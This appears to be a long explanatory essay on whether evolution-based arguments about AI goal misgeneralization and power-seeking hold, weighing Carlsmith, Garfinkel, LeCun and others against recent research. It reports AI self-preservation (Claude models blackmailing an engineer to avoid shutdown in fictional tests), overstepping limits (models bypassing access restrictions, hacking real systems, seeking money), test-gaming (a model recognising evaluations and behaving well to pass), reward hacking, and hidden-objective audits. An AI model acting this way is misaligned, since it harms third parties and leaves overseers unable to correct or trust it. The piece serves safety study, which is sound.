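In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a real case by training an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind collected further examples the same year, and both groups called the problem goal misgeneralization.

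The mismatch can arise without evolution, as it does in the maze and in CoinRun. It requires only a criterion that measures behaviour and training data in which two goals lead to the same behaviour. Something other than the score must then determine which goal the network learns. Carlsmith gives three reasons to think it might often learn the wrong one.

### Simpler goals

A proxy may be easier to learn than the selection criterion because it is simpler. Carlsmith argues that it would have been much easier to evolve an animal that cares about things like injury, sex and power than one with the explicit goal of passing on its genes, a concept that even humans lacked until recently.

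Human evolution is strong evidence for this, but evolution had to build minds from nothing. Carlsmith concedes in a parenthesis that starting with cognitively sophisticated agents might help. The point deserves more prominence, because developers usually train a large language model to predict enormous amounts of human text before they train it to behave well. When that later training begins, the model already has some grasp of honesty, harm and what its developers want.

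We can see the difference by counting the information needed to specify a goal. Suppose that building a concept of honesty from scratch takes 1,000 bits, while building one of pleasing the listener takes 50. A search that favours short specifications will strongly favour pleasing the listener. But if a network already contains both concepts, training only has to point to one of them, which might take 20 bits in either case, so pleasing the listener would no longer have an advantage.

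Simplicity may even favour the criterion. Humans have dozens of separate drives, which together are probably more complicated than a single wish to spread one's genes would be in a creature that understood genetics. But a system can have a concept without caring about it, like Ord's agents, who understand good behaviour but only want bananas. The argument from simplicity is most convincing for crude systems and for cues as obvious as a green arrow.

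### Faster feedback

Some criteria give feedback too slowly for a system to learn from them. Carlsmith's example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must make many correct moves in a row to find the keys needed to leave a level. If only one sequence of 20 moves led to a key, and the player had four options for each move, a program that moved at random would find the key about once in a trillion attempts. A program rewarded only for finding keys would almost never receive a reward.

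Programmers can get round this by adding a reward that works like curiosity. The program earns it by finding sensory data that it can't predict very well, which gives it a reason to explore, and exploring eventually leads it to keys. But a program that valued surprise for its own sake might stare at random static for ever, because static never becomes predictable.

The programmers chose the curiosity reward, however, so it is a proxy objective and not a learned proxy. The *Montezuma's Revenge* example shows that a goal with fast feedback can help a learner, but the evidence that a search will arrive at such a goal by itself comes mainly from evolution. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes two processes that shape animal brains. Evolution works over generations and shapes, among other things, an animal's internal reward function.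 Learning works within a lifetime and adjusts the animal's behaviour to get more pleasure and less pain. An animal can learn to avoid fire from the pain of a burn, whereas any effect on its number of grandchildren would come too late to teach it. Ackley and Littman gave their agents a similar arrangement, with the evaluation network serving as pleasure and pain.

Gradient descent does not normally tune a separate reward function inside the network, and on many tasks the loss provides feedback after every example. The argument from feedback therefore depends heavily on evolution. It becomes more relevant to AI when developers train a system on long tasks and grade only the result. A system that spends days on a piece of software before receiving a grade might come to value signs of progress, such as a growing number of passed tests. Carlsmith makes no concession specific to this argument,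 but developers could address the problem by grading the intermediate steps. They would then have to choose what to reward at each step, and might choose a bad proxy themselves.

### Good behaviour as a means to an end

Carlsmith's other argument is about systems with strategic awareness, which understand their own situation. Suppose such a system wants only to prove as many theorems as possible. It can work out that if it does well in training, its designers will deploy it, which will give it more influence over the world and perhaps more computers for proving theorems. It therefore has a reason to behave well for now. Many other goals would give a system the same reason, but few goals consist of wanting to behave well for its own sake. Carlsmith thinks this might make a search for good behaviour more likely to find a system that behaves well only as a means to something else.

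This argument does not depend on evolution. Our ancestors did not know natural selection existed, so they did not have children in order to meet its criterion. Human evolution therefore contains no example of agents who understood the process selecting them and deliberately acted in the way it favored.

The argument depends on an assumption about how likely training is to find each goal, as well as on how many goals there are, because gradient descent does not select goals with equal probability. Suppose 1,000 goals would all lead to good behaviour in training, and ten of them involve wanting to behave well for its own sake. If training is equally likely to produce any of the 1,000, the chance of getting one of those ten is 1%. If each of the ten is 99 times as likely as each of the others, the chance rises to 50%.

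Carlsmith's most important concession here is that the best performers might care about the criterion they are graded on for its own sake. A system with an ulterior motive has to keep working out what its graders want and whether cooperating still serves that motive, which takes effort and leaves room for mistakes. He also thinks developers might find ways to detect bad objectives, even if training doesn't remove them automatically.

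This is less reassuring if the system is very capable, because it might play along without making any mistakes, and then its motives would not affect its score. The essay *Returning to ARC* discusses the possibility that "training-gaming", or behaving well in order to do well in training, will emerge in very capable models regardless of the details of training. If so, research on making training generalize better would not solve the problem.

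### What Anthropic found in Claude

Carlsmith called the frequency of these problems an open empirical question, and researchers have since begun to measure how trained values carry over to new situations in widely used AI systems. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which in fictional scenarios sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down. The tests gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

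They first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant had resisted temptation. This had surprisingly little effect. Responses in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values worked much better. They then tried conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. These looked much less like the tests but achieved the same improvement with far less text. The table gives the amounts in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

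| Additional training data | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in scenarios like the tests | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning and more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

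The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. The wording of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last stage of preparing these conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this stage, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and developers reward the results.

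These experiments closely resemble the maze. A model trained on thousands of similar temptations could learn to behave ethically, or it could learn to refuse when an email account contains an engineer's secrets, and either would earn a perfect score on those examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Advice about a user's copyright dispute has little in common with the blackmail test except the principles involved, so a model that does better on the test after training on such advice has probably learned something about those principles.

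Other researchers have also produced improvements that carry over to new settings. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer behavioural audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well. But the agents worked on failures that already had good public tests, whereas nobody may think to test for a learned proxy until it causes trouble.

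Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also says that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Poor generalization is compatible with the results on advice, which show that broad generalization is possible with the right data, not that developers usually achieve it. Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said that he remained very worried about future ones.

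This work is unlikely to produce a single figure for how often systems learn proxies. The same model misbehaved 15% of the time or 1% of the time, depending on which examples the researchers added. Such figures also leave out the cases that worry Carlsmith most. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. The blackmail tests could not have harmed anyone, because the engineer was fictional. Developers have to train and test mostly on safe inputs and hope that good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones.

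Good behavior in training might carry over to new situations even if the system's goals are strange. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. For example, a system that learned to seek arrows instead of exits would still reliably guide people out of any building where the arrows point to the exits.

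### Which of the reasons the results support

These results give some support to a modified form of the argument from simplicity. Narrow examples tended to produce narrow good behaviour, much as a network might learn to pursue the arrow. But a small amount of well-written advice improved behaviour in very different situations, as one would expect if the model already had the relevant concepts and training only had to point to them. Carlsmith's concession about sophisticated agents therefore looks right.

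The original fault in Claude 4 is not a clear example of a learned proxy, though. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and included almost no practice in acting independently with software tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model reverted to what it had learned from predicting text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the blackmail came from habits that safety training had failed to replace rather than from a goal it had rewarded.

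The results have little bearing on the argument from feedback. Most of the experiments trained models to imitate finished text, which provides feedback on every token, so there was no slow criterion for a faster proxy to replace. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat for rewards if its training encouraged cheating. Testing the argument would require comparing training on long tasks graded at the end with training on the same tasks graded step by step.

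The most relevant evidence for the claim that systems may behave well only as a means to an end is Sonnet 4.5's performance on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team identified a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate then rose to about 8%.

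The instrumental argument would predict that a system behaves better when it knows that someone is testing it. But the model might also have learned to behave especially well in situations that look like tests, with no further aim. The signs of a test would then be a cue like the green arrow. If the model were protecting a hidden goal, its misbehaviour outside tests should tend to serve that goal, whereas a habit would produce more scattered failures. The 8% figure cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a model's written reasoning may become less useful for doing so. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

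## Whether human power-seeking tells us anything about AI

A popular argument against worrying about AI is that people evolved to want power because it benefited their ancestors, and AI systems have no ancestors. Carlsmith replies in section 4.2 of his report, where he defends instrumental convergence. Ben Garfinkel thought the reply gave the argument far too little weight.

### The case against ambitious machines

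Carlsmith cites *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They think people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in human history. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped individuals gain rank and so reproduce. But Zador and LeCun say intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or sharp claws, and no more creates a wish to dominate than horns do. They argue that AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

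Zador and LeCun conclude from the behavior of other intelligent animals that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males occasionally fight for access to them.

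The elephants show that an animal can be intelligent without trying to dominate others, but not that only an instinct can make an animal seek dominance. Male elephants have an urge to fight because fighting benefited their ancestors. An animal would not need this urge if it could work out for itself when fighting would help it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. He compares the fear of AI to a fear that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. Human reasoning, he argues, comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it evolved by natural selection, which is competitive. Pinker thinks a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos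 of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which cleverly barbecue themselves for people to eat. In a remark that introduces his later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he says that stories about evil AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

Carlsmith can accept most of this. He too treats intelligence and goals as separate, since he worries about very capable systems with goals that nobody intended. Pinker's explanation of human ambition also fits Carlsmith's account of search. If people enjoy status and control because these once led to more surviving children, then ambition is a learned proxy for having surviving children. AI systems could acquire the same proxy if power helped them score well in training. Carlsmith mentions this possibility in a footnote, crediting Richard Ngo, but concentrates on systems that seek power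 only as a means to other goals.

### Power as a means

Carlsmith's main reply is that the case for AI power-seeking is based on power being useful for pursuing objectives, so a system with problematic objectives will by default have a reason to seek it. The case was never that AI will seek power because humans do. He complains that some versions of the evolutionary objection don't address the argument about power's usefulness. Zador and LeCun's article doesn't, but both men discussed it soon afterwards in an online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

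In that debate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a small mathematical model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the human alone and 1 point if it presses the button first. So the best policy is to press the button, though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power.

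LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. If the objective also takes away 5 points for switching off the human, pressing the button leaves the robot with −4, so it won't press it. Zador objected that the human or other robots might retaliate. He added that an all-powerful robot would have many other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he wanted to avoid this too, and that a penalty for harming the human would not prevent it.

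Russell's example shows that a machine can have a reason to disable people without any evolved drive to dominate, but not that designers will fail to give it stronger reasons not to. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that the main disagreement was over whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk of an existential catastrophe. According to *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence Between LeCun*, the debate seems to have changed few minds.

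LeCun also argued that goals adopted as a means are much weaker than built-in ones, since orangutans would otherwise try to dominate one another. But domination may be of little use to an animal that mostly lives alone, and orangutans can't plan years ahead as an APS system could. His stronger point was that a robot has no more reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Short, finite tasks do give a system less reason to hold on to power, but running a company or a power grid has no natural end.

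LeCun's safeguards are easiest to imagine as terms a programmer writes into an objective. Designers who train a neural network can put a penalty in the reward, but they can't be sure the network's goals will include what the penalty was meant to protect. LeCun did say that future systems would need a trainable part in their objectives so that people could teach them to behave. This teaching would have the same problem as the green arrow in the maze example, because a network can learn to avoid the cases its teachers punish without learning what those cases have in common.

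### People who don't seem to want power

Carlsmith also considers a nearly opposite objection, that plenty of intelligent people are not particularly power-hungry. He quotes Pinker's joke that we already know of an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer, namely women. He notes a possible tension between this objection and the evolutionary one, which explains why humans do seek power.

He answers that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. Hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A founder with a one in 100,000 chance of making the billion can expect an average of $10,000 for years of exhausting work, while collecting the cheque takes a minute's walk. Power is hard for most people to get because their abilities are close to those of their peers, and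 because laws, other people and their own ethics constrain them.

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel offers the couch potato as a counterexample to the idea that planning leads to ambition. This person makes plans, such as when he considers going to the gym and decides against it, and he understands what power is. Garfinkel doubts that slightly different objectives would turn him into a tyrant. Carlsmith replies that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that a couch potato with superhuman abilities might find many kinds of power just as easy to get. He concedes that excellent scientists can be rather like couch potatoes in other respects, so great technical ability needn't come with much desire for power.

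People who don't pursue power are therefore weak evidence about AI systems that could easily get it. But they are evidence for Carlsmith's suggestion that incentives and constraints might control an imperfectly aligned system, as long as it cannot easily escape them.

### When training resembles evolution

Carlsmith also replies that some ways of training AI resemble evolution. He mentions environments in which many agents learn together, and the "league" in which versions of AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, improved by playing against one another. Where agents compete, controlling resources can help them win, as it did in the hide-and-seek experiment. But this reply applies only to certain training methods, and their designers can still change what counts as winning.

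Competition between finished systems might have a similar effect. *The Selfish Machine* discusses an argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that AI systems will evolve selfishness and a desire to dominate after all. Its author had assumed that natural selection was the only plausible source of selfishness, and was alarmed enough by the argument to write a reply with the philosopher Simon Friederich. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) also says that the debate about catastrophic risk gives surprisingly little attention to natural selection and usually relies on instrumental convergence. Garfinkel suggested in his review that if some kinds of AI keep outcompeting others, future systems may all end up with the same competitive traits, whether or not anyone has worked out how to align them.

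If these writers are right, "AI did not evolve" is true of today's systems but could become less true. That would weaken the evolutionary objection, but it would not support Carlsmith's own argument, which is about what a single system would have reason to do even without competitors.

Carlsmith thinks the objection is strongest as a claim about training. Evolution wasn't aimed at producing humans who don't seek power, but developers can try to train APS systems to avoid unintended power-seeking, and doing so across a wide enough range of situations may not be very hard. He takes this possibility seriously, but points out that a system that still had bad objectives would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help it, and plan towards its objectives in other ways, yet consistently pass over plans that involved seeking power. He calls this "a delicate dance".

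### What human ancestors were rewarded for

Garfinkel thinks the difference in training deserves much more weight. He argues that violence, manipulation and other ways of gaining power often helped human ancestors pass on their genes. He recalls that high-end estimates of past violence would imply that the average person who passed on their genes committed something like 0.25 murders. He also cites David Geary's book *The Origin of Mind*, which describes human evolution as mainly a struggle with other people for control of resources, and much of human behaviour as the product of an evolved motive to control.

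Garfinkel gave the murder figure from memory ("if I remember correctly"). If every killing has one killer and the population is stable, the average number of killings per person equals the share of people who die by violence. A figure of 0.25 for the whole population would therefore mean that a quarter of all people died by violence. People who left descendants might have killed more or less often than average. The figure also doesn't measure whether killing helped the killers have children, which is what matters for selection.

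Garfinkel's argument doesn't depend on the figure being right. Even if only one successful ancestor in a hundred gained by killing someone, evolution would have rewarded murder far more than any developer knowingly would. He expects that an AI system would virtually never be rewarded for opportunistic murder or similar acts. It could fairly regularly be rewarded for the opposite, such as letting a particular person switch it off, whereas evolution rarely rewarded anyone for allowing themselves to be killed.

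Garfinkel therefore learns little from Carlsmith's observation that human power-seeking is "quite compatible with the instrumental convergence thesis". Given their history, it would be strange if humans consistently refrained from aggressive power-seeking, whether or not the thesis is true. Suppose that humans would be 99% likely to seek power if the thesis is true and 95% likely if it is false. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the thesis should become only about 51% confident after learning that humans seek power.

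This seems right, but it weakens Carlsmith's case only a little, because his main argument is about the usefulness of power. It also counts against anyone who finds the origins of human ambition reassuring about AI. Showing that evolution gave humans a special reason to want power removes one piece of evidence that AI will want it, but doesn't provide evidence that AI won't.

### Can training put power off-limits?

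Garfinkel then uses human history as a reason for optimism. Our ancestors sometimes gained by violence, but they also faced retaliation or ostracism for it. He says that even this mixed feedback left many people treating some acts as close to off-limits. He asks readers to imagine that they could achieve some cherished objective by disembowelling an acquaintance with their bare hands and teeth. Most would refuse without weighing the benefits. Garfinkel expects that an AI system could learn the same reaction more reliably, because its trainers would penalise such acts every time they saw them.

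In a footnote, Carlsmith responds to the idea that people rarely even consider murder. He thinks this habit makes sense mainly because murder seldom serves people's objectives. A sociopath in a violent, lawless place would probably consider it much more often. Garfinkel had a slightly different idea, that a system might think of murder and accurately predict its benefits, but still give the plan a terrible score because it involves murder. Such a system would not have to overlook murder or its benefits in order to reject it.

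His example is a robot that learns from human feedback. Its trainers penalise anything close to violence in many different situations. They also penalise it for walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT", but training includes only one such door. The robot learns to avoid only that door, so in a new building it walks through fire exits but remains peaceful, which makes it misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith found the example useful and admitted that ignoring a rule about doors doesn't obviously give a system a reason to gain power. He suspected that objectives about achieving results lead to power-seeking more readily than objectives about following rules, and thought his report should have been clearer about this.

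Garfinkel added that a helpful assistant and a competent world conqueror behave very differently. If training moved a system from one to the other in small steps, it would pass through clumsy threats and failed attempts at conquest, which people would notice and penalise. Carlsmith replied that a system can learn through trial and error how to plan, and then carry out a plan that nobody rewarded. He also worried more about trainers rewarding good behaviour from a system that was waiting for a chance to misbehave than about them rewarding openly bad behaviour. Garfinkel acknowledged that planning could make dangerous changes harder to see, but was unsure how much risk it added.

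Carlsmith largely agreed with the central point. He wrote that training an aversion to bad forms of power-seeking might work even if a system's other objectives were imperfect, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. But developers would have to specify which acts they meant. A system trained never to murder might find a near-substitute, such as freezing people in cryonic storage. A blanket aversion to anything that resembles power-seeking would not work either, because a useful system sometimes has to keep itself running or gather new information. Carlsmith also wondered whether the aversion would be deep enough to survive large gains in capability. Some people think rule-like objectives are unnatural and likely to break down as systems improve, though he said he didn't fully understand why.

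Garfinkel's human example also supports the worry about substitutes. It is persuasive largely because it involves killing with hands and teeth. People who could never kill an acquaintance that way have dropped bombs on strangers, signed orders for executions or looked away while others did the killing. Their aversion is real, but it is much stronger against some ways of causing death than others. A system with superhuman abilities would have more ways to cause death, including many that its trainers had never thought to penalise.

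### Unauthorized actions by recent models

In 2021 Carlsmith and Garfinkel could only argue about hypothetical systems. Developers have since trained widely used models to respect limits and avoid harm, and have published examples of the models failing to do so. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around access restrictions, exploited a basic software flaw or submitted a form on a real website when it should not have. The company says these cases had minimal real-world impact, but it has stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

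More serious cases occurred during tests of cybersecurity skills. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. In these exercises, the models were instructed to break into a fictional target and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet. The model went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

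Some of this behaviour looks like power-seeking. Carlsmith's examples of unintended power-seeking include hacking, breaking out of a contained environment and getting access to money. In the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 tried to get money and accounts because it needed them for the next step of its task. As in Russell's coffee example, it had a reason to seek these resources without having evolved to want wealth.

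But these incidents fall well short of what Carlsmith fears. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to evade oversight or worked with other agents. The models did not conceal what they had done, and some tried to stop the task. The company identified recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that let it carry on. This is a problem with what the model cares about, not just a mistake about whether the systems were real. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

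"Reckless pursuit of a task" is therefore a better description than "a bid for power". The exercises are also a poor test of whether systems with peaceful goals seek power, because breaking into a computer was the assignment. Case studies that Anthropic published in the summer of 2026 come closer to testing this. In simulated settings, models acted against a user's instructions for reasons beyond the task, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. But the researchers had built the scenarios to look for them, so the cases don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

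Garfinkel's expectation that training would almost never reward bad behaviour now looks too simple. Developers can reward it by accident when a model cheats in a way the grading program doesn't detect. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic paper from November 2025, describes an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of this. If rewarding cheating can have such wide effects, avoiding direct rewards for the worst acts is not enough to prevent them. But accidental rewards do not explain all bad behaviour. In its September assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which did not become more common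 as training went on.

The milder cases contain something like Carlsmith's near-substitutes. When Claude couldn't open a page directly with its web tool, it sometimes reached the page indirectly. This doesn't show that a trained aversion failed, because the limit was a technical barrier. But a model that had learned to respect the purpose of such limits would have stopped or asked.

Other evidence suggests that training helps. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests that Kutasov and colleagues discuss, and it found in its September assessment that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning made biased reasoning less common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. This program limits what a model can do without changing its objectives,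 so it could contribute to practical PS-alignment but not to full PS-alignment.

The evidence on whether more capable models are less restrained is mixed. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so newer models are not always less restrained. But those two models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The lower rate may not predict how they would behave if they believed the harm was real.

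## How AI development differs from evolution

Nobody managed human evolution, whereas developers decide how to train and test an AI system and whether to release it. Carlsmith acknowledges this difference and several others in his 2021 report. Some greatly weaken the comparison with evolution, but others help only if developers use them well.

### What people can steer

This difference most weakens the argument from the fate of the chimpanzees, who did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith adds that intelligence may not be the best explanation of human dominance, since a lone human without tools or education would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

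People control much of how they build AI, but perhaps not enough to get the outcome they want. That worry is behind Carlsmith's "somewhat sobering" remark in footnote 13. Developers choose a network's architecture, its training data, its loss function and when to stop training. But gradient descent sets the weights, and nobody yet knows how to write a chosen goal into them reliably. Similarly, someone in charge of human evolution could have chosen the climate, the predators and which individuals had children, but would still have had no direct way to make a brain care about genes.

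Such a person could have done much better than unguided evolution, though. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder can reject a sheepdog that bites children, even if the biting doesn't affect how many sheep it brings in. But a breeder who never took the dog to town wouldn't know to reject it for chasing bicycles.

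### How much AI systems will plan

In section 3.1, Carlsmith uses existing programs to support his warning that AI may plan much less than humans do. It was unclear whether AlphaStar did any high-level planning, though people might have expected *StarCraft* to require it. Similarly, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, which people might have expected them to need. If advanced AI hardly planned at all, the human example would matter less, because few systems would have goals of their own that could go wrong.

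This caution has less force now than in 2021. The Claude models in the cybersecurity incidents pursued their tasks over many steps. Carlsmith expected AI systems that plan mainly because they would be useful, and developers have since built them for that reason.

Carlsmith gave less weight to Yudkowsky's suggestion, quoted in footnote 50, that planning may appear by default in anything optimised hard enough. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Ben Garfinkel calls this prediction "almost certainly wrong". He doesn't see how a feedforward network with frozen weights, however large, could plan. In such a network, information passes once from input to output.

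Garfinkel's test for planning is whether a system can improve at a task without new experience of the world. A person who has to run several errands immediately might take an inefficient route, but would probably find a better one after thinking for a few minutes. A frozen feedforward network doesn't improve when given extra time. Garfinkel thought it possible that a network could learn to plan if it fed some of its results back into itself. He thought the most relevant evidence would be models that did dramatically better with more time to think.

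Carlsmith replied that they meant different things by planning. A fixed network could predict the results of several actions and choose among them while computing a single output. He would count this as planning, even if the network never improved.

The evidence Garfinkel asked for now exists. Since 2024 developers have trained language models to reason at length before answering, and these models do much better on hard problems when they have longer to reason. Each word a model writes becomes part of its next input, which gives it the feedback Garfinkel thought might be enough. But developers trained the models to reason because reasoning was useful, so their success isn't good evidence that planning emerges without developers aiming for it. A better, though modest, example is Jack Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku often planned a rhyme before it began a line of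 verse, which, as far as is known, nobody had set out to teach it.

Evolution gives only weak support to Yudkowsky's suggestion that optimizing anything hard enough will produce planners. Bacteria have been under selection for billions of years, with far shorter generations than humans, and they don't plan. Strong selection produced planners in a few lineages where planning was an advantage, which fits Carlsmith's argument from usefulness better.

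### Remedies that evolution lacked

In his discussion of search, Carlsmith mentions three ways designers might avoid or correct a learned proxy. They could start with a system that already understands the criterion, search for inputs that expose bad objectives, or learn to read a system's objectives from its internal states.

The first remedy is already in use, because language models learn concepts such as honesty from human text before safety training begins. The experiments in which Claude improved after a little written advice suggest that this early learning helps, but a system may still not care about the concepts it understands.

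Designers search for revealing inputs by putting a system in situations that its ordinary training did not cover, looking for bad behaviour, and training against whatever they find. Evolution could act only on situations that our ancestors met. An imaginary designer could have built a sperm bank in the Stone Age, explained its purpose, and bred only from the men who volunteered to donate. After enough generations, men might have become much keener to donate, but they might also have learned to volunteer only when the designer was watching.

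Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise alignment tests showed that the second possibility is now a practical problem. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) suggests searching hard for bad behaviour before a model understands that it is in training. But Carlsmith had observed in 2021 that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its situation. A model that learns about honesty from this text also learns about AI companies and their tests, so the first remedy makes the second harder to use. In 2025, Carlsmith wrote that the various ways to prevent an AI from faking good behaviour "could easily fail".

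Reading internal states could help with this, because a system that behaves well only during tests may differ inside from one that always behaves well. Natural selection could act on motives only through their effects. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that grade AI answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using interpretability tools, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

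This is encouraging, but the teams knew that something was wrong, and nobody knows how often similar methods would miss an objective that arose by accident. Carlsmith noted in November 2025 that researchers often find representations inside models that people can understand, but he warned of serious selection effects, since researchers are more likely to notice and report representations that make sense to them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards narrower, more practical uses. Current tools can sometimes find a bad objective, but they can't yet show that a system has none.

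### Genomes and minds

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has a more basic objection to the comparison. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, published in March 2023, he argued that we can learn "roughly nothing" from evolution about how hard it is to align machine-learning systems. Evolution selects genomes, he says, and a genome mostly specifies how a brain will learn and does not directly contain a person's values, whereas training acts on the network that stores what the system has learned, including any values it has.

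| What it does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations |

Natural selection works on the first row of this table and gradient descent on the second. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) acknowledges that genes wire up a few behaviours directly, such as the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, and influence values by determining which experiences feel rewarding. But most of what a person learns disappears when the person dies. Pope estimates that a brain makes at least two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution adjusts the genome once in that time.

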